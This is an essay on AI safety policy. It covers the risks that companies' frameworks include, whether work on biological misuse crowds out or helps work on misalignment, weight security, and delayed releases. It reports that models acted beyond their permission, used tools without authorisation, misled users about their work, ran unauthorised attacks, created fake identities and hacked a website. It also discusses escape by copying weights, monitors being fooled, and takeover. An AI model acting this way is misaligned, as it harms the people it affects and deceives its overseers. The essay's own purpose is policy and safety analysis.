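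The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final version, discrimination belongs to a broader group of risks to fundamental rights, public health and society. Signatories must consider that group when they look for further systemic risks, but they have some discretion over whether a particular model poses one.

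Alignment researchers have little reason to complain about this list, because it puts loss of control on the same level as CBRN weapons. AI ethics scholars have a stronger case, since a company will probably do less about a risk it has to look for than about one it has to assess. The AI Act deals with discrimination separately, through rules for particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit, while the code applies to the general-purpose models underneath. Kyle similarly answered that other programmes handle bias, but Britain relied mainly on a grant scheme and a programme of guidance, whereas Europe's rules are legal duties.

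The focus on biological weapons is also an unlikely explanation for how the code treated discrimination. Four risks kept a guaranteed place, and the drafters could have added discrimination as a fifth without removing CBRN weapons. They also kept manipulation on the list, so they did not limit it to weapons and loss of control over AI.

### What companies promise to assess

AI companies had even more freedom to choose. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which "severe risks" from their models would become intolerable. The text did not specify which risks counted as severe, so each company could decide for itself.

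Google, OpenAI and Anthropic listed similar risks in their safety frameworks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, found that all three covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and models' ability to act autonomously. Some companies also considered persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception.

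By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored them against 65 criteria, based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored at least two of the four risks in the EU code, but only Google DeepMind monitored all four.

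Loss of control was therefore on many of the lists, but it is hard to tell from a list what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues found that plans for reducing the risk were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies typically described open research questions where they should have described safeguards. The table shows how four of the frameworks treated the two kinds of danger.

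| Company | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Covers it, but treats its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and sets no level of acceptable risk |
| OpenAI | Sets three goals for safeguards: resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and limiting access to trusted users | Tracks several abilities separately, such as self-replication and hiding skills from testers |
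| xAI | Defines unacceptable harm as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon | Does not define how much risk it would accept |
| Cohere | Excludes radiological and nuclear weapons | Excludes autonomy and self-replication |

xAI's account of how someone might use AI to make a weapon was the most detailed of its kind in any framework. The company had apparently thought much harder about the path to a biological attack than about how it might lose control of a model. This supports Stein-Perlman's similar judgement from the summer of 2025, although both assessments rely on published documents. A company might do more than it promises, or less.

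The companies' plans for biology were also weak in places. Every company scored 10% or less on setting measurable standards for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attackers trying to get past a filter. Most described their danger thresholds in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". Even if biology did take effort from misalignment at these companies, that effort did not produce precise commitments about biology.

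OpenAI and Meta both say that to be included in their frameworks, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The measurability requirement is direct evidence for part of the claim that companies prefer biological misuse because they can measure it. Cohere gave a related reason for excluding autonomy and self-replication, writing that research on them lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would occur.

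A preference for measurable risks could come from convenience, but it could also come from the reasonable view that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's framework still includes loss of control despite this preference. One of its few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself, is several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

The same rules do more to exclude present-day harms. Discrimination is easy to measure, but it usually builds up gradually through many decisions, and it existed before AI, so it would probably not qualify as sudden or new. A company that adopts these rules will leave out most of what AI ethics scholars study, whether or not it also worries about pathogens. The frameworks contain some exceptions. Meta, for instance, counts widespread economic damage from fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it wants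 to prevent.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their omissions, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. No company had a serious process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. A subject missing from the early lists therefore has no obvious way onto later ones, which strengthens the AI ethics scholars' worry that drafters keep copying the same categories.

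Laws make it more important which risks a company's framework covers. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Under such a law, a company can be penalized for breaking a commitment on biological weapons, but not for failing to prevent discrimination if its framework makes no commitment on it.

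Raman and colleagues proposed a broader list, recommending thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including CBRN weapons, discrimination, toxic content, and social and economic disruption. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious use. They widened it after a workshop and after seeing the second draft of the EU code, which suggests that a narrow list can grow when other people comment on it.

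They also wrote that a continued focus on misuse of advanced capabilities risks coming "at the expense of tackling current AI hazards". They cite Khlaaf and colleagues for this and offer no new measurements, so their support for the argument adds little evidence.

### Promises and tests

Comparing several years of system cards would better show whether biology had displaced other subjects, because the cards cover tests that companies actually ran. Ho and Berg's review of eight companies examined only biological tests, so it cannot show what share of all testing was biological.

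Counting the tests would also be less informative than it sounds. A company can run thousands of automated questions about racial bias in an afternoon, but a biology trial with novices in a laboratory takes months. Bias might easily rank first by number of questions even though biology would rank first by cost. Counting pages is no better, because a company may say little about a biological test for security reasons and describe at length a strange conversation in which its model lied.

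It would be more useful to know whether a result changed anything, and companies do sometimes announce a change of plan.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes the decision to a failure to meet safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot*, The Blaze, 2026). She also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

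OpenAI designed its new ChatGPT model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. According to the Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026), the model sometimes went too far. During one task it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than earlier models to mislead people about what it had done.

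This was misalignment but not loss of control, since OpenAI could still stop the model and did.

In 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, they added safeguards and released the models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over misalignment, which fits the earlier point that companies have no equivalent of a weapons filter for that risk. Misalignment therefore had a larger effect on this release than biological risk had on those of 2025, even though the plans for misalignment in companies' frameworks were thin.

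The decision came after several embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and The Straits Times reports that one of OpenAI's models had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. These incidents are a simpler explanation for the company's caution than a change in its concern about biology. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because few businesses would trust an agent that misreports its own work.

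OpenAI had released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September despite such warnings. According to The Blaze, Britain's AI Security Institute tested that model in a simulation and found that it developed and tried out an unauthorised attack in 38.8% of runs, more than four times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also created fake identities almost three times as often. Origo notes that, according to OpenAI's own documents, GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true if the model behaved better in most situations but worse in the institute's simulation.

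One cancelled release cannot show how OpenAI divided its effort between 2023 and 2025. An alignment researcher could argue that OpenAI could have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra instead of cancelling its release if the company had worked as seriously on misalignment as on weapons filters in those years. That may be true, but Jain described a different constraint. She said "there's always a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and the persistence that OpenAI had built into the model to make it more useful also led it to exceed its limits. OpenAI may still use the underlying model as the starting point for further training.

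## Where work on biological misuse helps or hinders work on other risks

Work on one risk can also help with another. A filter, security team or reporting procedure that a company sets up to guard against terrorists might later help it control a misaligned model. Anthropic is the best case to examine, because one of its staff has publicly described what its policy achieved and what he regrets about it.

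Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky (2026) gave his personal view of the old policy the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had started advising Anthropic on the old policy about a year after its adoption, joined the company full time in January 2025, and pushed for the change.

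### What the weapons filters cost

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy. Researchers prioritised the filters largely because of the policy. Staff in many departments also had to build the filters into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the model used the filters too. These staff were busy with other priorities, but they did the work because the company had publicly committed to the goal.

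He is much less sure that it was worth "all of the energy and prioritization it got". In a footnote about the filter research, he concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time, but he leans towards thinking the project was a good choice because it was fairly quick and produced something useful. He also says his readers probably care more about other kinds of danger than about novices making weapons.

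Alignment researchers could reasonably quote this, but Karnofsky does not say that work on biology displaced theirs, or what the filter researchers would otherwise have done. He warns that demanding policies can divert safety-minded employees from their top priorities, because those employees often do the work of complying, but he gives no case of this happening at Anthropic. He also has reason to stress both the old policy's successes, as an employee, and its costs, as an advocate of its replacement.

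In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disputed that the filters were a success, writing that they would barely inconvenience a serious attacker. His main example turned out to concern a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from its claim at the time. One of the people behind the example then said they had later found a weakness in the biological filters too, and that reporting it had led to a fix. So the policy probably did make the filters stronger, but how well they protect against a determined attacker remains uncertain.

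### From weapons thresholds to risk reports

One hope is that companies learn to manage a risk by working on weapons, then apply the same method to AI autonomy. The history only partly fits this sequence, since Anthropic's first policy already had a threshold for autonomy, but the method did spread across subjects. In late 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposed six abilities that should trigger costly safeguards. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned hacking, and the others were persuasion and automating AI research.

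For automated AI research, Karnofsky wanted companies to have a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter a model that seeks power against their wishes. He acknowledged that nobody knew when this would be reliably possible.

A report that Anthropic wrote in May 2025 is a better example of work on one risk helping work on another. When the company turned on its ASL-3 protections, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering everything in one place showed where the weakest points were. Since then, when staff have proposed loosening a filter, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

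Anthropic describes its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, as an extension of that document. They cover all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, which METR thought were getting too little attention from companies. So a procedure that Anthropic developed for chemical and biological weapons now applies to misalignment too. It is too early to know whether the reports will make any model safer.

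Anthropic had hoped that its work on biological risk would help AI safety more broadly. If a model clearly crossed a dangerous threshold, the company planned to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It now says this mostly did not work, because its biology tests could not clearly show whether the risk was low or high. That uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to slow down.

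The higher thresholds may have made honest assessment harder. Under the old policy, a model that reached the next level for weapons or for AI research would have needed protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that in time without a pause, or something close to one. He felt great pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Center for the Governance of AI, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for the change and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. The problem affected weapons and AI research equally, so using the weapons format for other dangers extended its faults to them.

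### Protecting the weights

Security is the most obvious case where work on biological misuse also helps with misalignment. Terrorists who want a model without its filters could try to steal its weights, and a misaligned model would have to copy those weights to keep running outside its developer's control. Limits on how much data can leave the company's computers would hinder both. Karnofsky credits the policy with a concerted effort on security, including such limits.

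But a misaligned model that writes code for its developer is more like an employee than an outside thief. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was supposed to stop technically skilled employees from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thinks that would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the protections were weak against human insiders, they would probably also be weak against a capable model working inside the company. Anthropic's new list of goals addresses this more directly by including central records of important development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This is still a plan, and nobody has yet shown that it would catch a model trying to escape.

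Karnofsky also worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to underinvest in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of threats. If so, the company may have been less prepared for both misalignment and misuse.

Habryka describes a more indirect harm. Many people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would eventually protect its models from state hackers, although a RAND report on the subject calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". When people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would object that China could steal it, and they would cite Anthropic's commitment. In his account, the commitment made an AI race look less dangerous. This is one person's memory of private conversations, and another participant, who had often discussed security with funders and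 policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention the policy.

### Fooling a filter and fooling a supervisor

Some researchers think that work on jailbreaks will also help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People could not check everything such a system did, so they would need other AI models to do much of the checking. The system might find answers that these models wrongly approve, much as a user finds wording that a filter wrongly lets through. Techniques that make filters harder to fool might therefore also make the checking models harder to fool.

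This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy. Karnofsky expects the skills Anthropic gained from its filters to be useful for future defences against misuse, but he does not say that they will help with misaligned models.

Work on biological misuse may also contribute less to this research than it seems. In an online debate from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, one safety researcher argued that a company could stop most would-be bioterrorists without making its models much harder to fool. A novice would probably need hundreds of answers. The company could leave dangerous biology out of its main model, offer a separate version to customers who prove their identity, and watch for worrying patterns of questions.

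Checking customers' identities and removing virology from training data do not help an AI supervisor evaluate a stronger model's work. Monitoring for patterns across many conversations might help detect misalignment, because signs of it could also emerge gradually. But if the cheapest defences against bioterrorism are mostly identity checks and data filtering, a company concerned only with biological misuse has little reason to fund research that would help with supervision.

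### Outside evaluators

National security gives governments a strong reason to examine AI models before release, and evaluators with access to a model can test it for more than weapons knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, used its access to run tests that found models deceiving people and acting without permission. But the institute had planned to test for loss of control from the start, so it might have gained the same access without the concern about biology.

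Anthropic's new policy also calls for outside experts to read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions, so they would see the company's reasoning about misalignment as well as weapons. The policy requires this only once models are far more capable because, Karnofsky says, external review is experimental and a mistake could have serious consequences. He says the company is already trying out external review and that the capability threshold for requiring it should ideally be lower.

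Habryka thinks the effort to build up evaluators was a mistake. He says that around 2023 the AI safety community had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down immediately and asking companies and governments to promise to act if a model proved dangerous. Most chose the second, which required organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to do the testing. He estimates, without giving data, that about 60% of the community's talent and funding moved to plans of this kind, and calls this the decision that most affected where people in AI safety worked.

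Karnofsky replied that interest in testing came before the conditional promises, that testing had other benefits, and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Someone involved in hiring at METR wrote that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety. Another commenter listed 14 staff who had been around the field for years. The METR employee admitted overstating the point, but went through the names and argued that most had never held such a job. The employee then listed 30 people at Anthropic with experience in safety research, as evidence of where the talent had gone. Habryka accepted that AI companies had taken more people, but said he cared less about technical researchers than about organisers and communicators.

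Even if Habryka is right, he describes competition between testing and political campaigning. METR mostly tests what models can do by themselves, and Apollo studies deception, so people who joined either were usually working on problems closely related to loss of control. The exchange therefore gives very little evidence about whether biology drew anyone away from that work.

### Fraud, abuse images and discrimination

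Karnofsky asks whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many. For present-day harms, much depends on whether a filter can detect the harm from the content alone. Abuse images seem the most promising case, because the evidence is in the image itself. A company that has already built a system to check every output, review mistakes and handle appeals could probably extend it to cover these images.

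Fraud is harder to spot because a message asking a customer to update their bank details may be a scam or routine business, and the model usually can't distinguish the two. The AI company might do better by looking at an account's behaviour over time, and a team that watches for weapons projects would have some of the tools to do this.

A filter helps least with discrimination, which often doesn't show in any one conversation. If a model advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than men with the same experience, each answer looks reasonable, and only a comparison of many answers would reveal the bias. Blocking the topic wouldn't help either, since people need advice about pay.

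Incident reporting could transfer more easily. Staff who record suspected weapons projects could use much the same procedure for a biased hiring tool, if the rules count bias as an incident. The obstacle is how the rules define an incident, and the priority given to weapons does some harm here. In the *Sketch*, Karnofsky looked for dangers with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least some chance of causing more than $100 billion. He thought fraud might not qualify, because banks would respond to early cases by improving their defences. This test is a sensible way to choose which risks justify delaying a model, but a company that used it to decide which incidents to record would miss most of the harm that people suffer from AI today.

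### Keeping a model from the public

Some measures against misuse conflict directly with work on loss of control. A company that doubts its safeguards can delay releasing a model, which keeps the model away from terrorists. But the company's own staff may go on using it, and hardly anyone outside the company can see how it behaves.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues against this. Its author expects the greatest danger to come from models that do AI research inside a company. If such a model had goals of its own, it could pass them on to its successor, and testing the successor before release would come too late. The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop. In it, a model called Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor by the end of 2027, while the public uses systems that are months behind and few outsiders know enough to object.

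Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training, since the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Earlier release would have let more people discover what the model could do, given safety researchers a better system to study and work with, and left one company with less power.

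The author thinks delaying a model's release probably reduces the danger of misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is likely to do harm after that, because society will have had less practice dealing with capable AI. The author also sets out serious objections. Competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research, and a delayed release may be a first step towards delaying internal use. A company can also give selected outsiders early access. The author thinks this loses most of the benefits of a full release, but the British institute's tests show that a few outsiders with good access can find a lot.

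The conflict is probably milder for biology than for hacking. A model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much, whereas people who repair software need much the same help as those who attack it. A company with good biological filters can therefore release the model and let everyone observe the rest of its behaviour. This helps people who worry about misalignment, but the filters no longer provide that benefit if the company publishes the weights.

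Withholding a model because of misalignment causes the same difficulty. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected users from the model's behaviour but also prevented outside researchers from studying that behaviour in ordinary use. According to the essay, such a delay would be acceptable if the company also stopped using the model internally and slowed development.

### Slowing AI down

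Slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time. It may not also reduce biological risk, because it might prolong a period in which AI helps attackers more than defenders.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues against hurrying to build superintelligence as protection from pandemics. Slower AI development would postpone new biological dangers, because even a model that refuses every dangerous request would speed up biology as a whole. If AI packed a century of research into ten years, a malicious scientist could exploit the results in 2036 instead of 2126, and governments would have far less time to prepare.

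The argument depends on the assumption that nobody can yet make a pathogen capable of killing everyone. One reader thought that some governments probably could already, and that the main concern was AI giving terrorists the same ability. If that is right, part of the danger exists with or without AI, and slowing AI down would delay any protection that better AI might bring. Another reader objected that, in the essay, AI speeds up dangerous research but not the work of controlling it. A third suggested steering AI towards monitoring and early warning, which could gain time without speeding up everything else.

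A calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. It covers the years between when AI becomes useful to attackers and when society has reliable defences.

| | Length of the period | Biological catastrophe, per year | Biological catastrophe, whole period | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 5 years | 0.4% | About 2% | 10% |
| Slow, with the same yearly risk | 10 years | 0.4% | About 4% | 6% |
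| Slow, with half the yearly risk | 10 years | 0.2% | About 2% | 6% |

The two aims conflict only if slowing down doesn't lower the yearly biological risk enough to offset the extra years. Even then, slowing down is worthwhile on these figures, because it adds two percentage points of biological risk but removes four of takeover risk. Someone who put the chance of takeover at only 1% under fast development and 0.6% under slow development would conclude the opposite.

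The timing of the slowdown also matters. A pause before models can help attackers would not prolong the dangerous period, but it might hold back alignment research. Karnofsky told Habryka that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models while removing almost no immediate danger. Habryka agreed that the ideal moment would have been later, at about the level of ability he expects models to have in early 2027. But he saw no prospect of arranging a worldwide pause within a year, so he wanted governments to pause as soon as they could.
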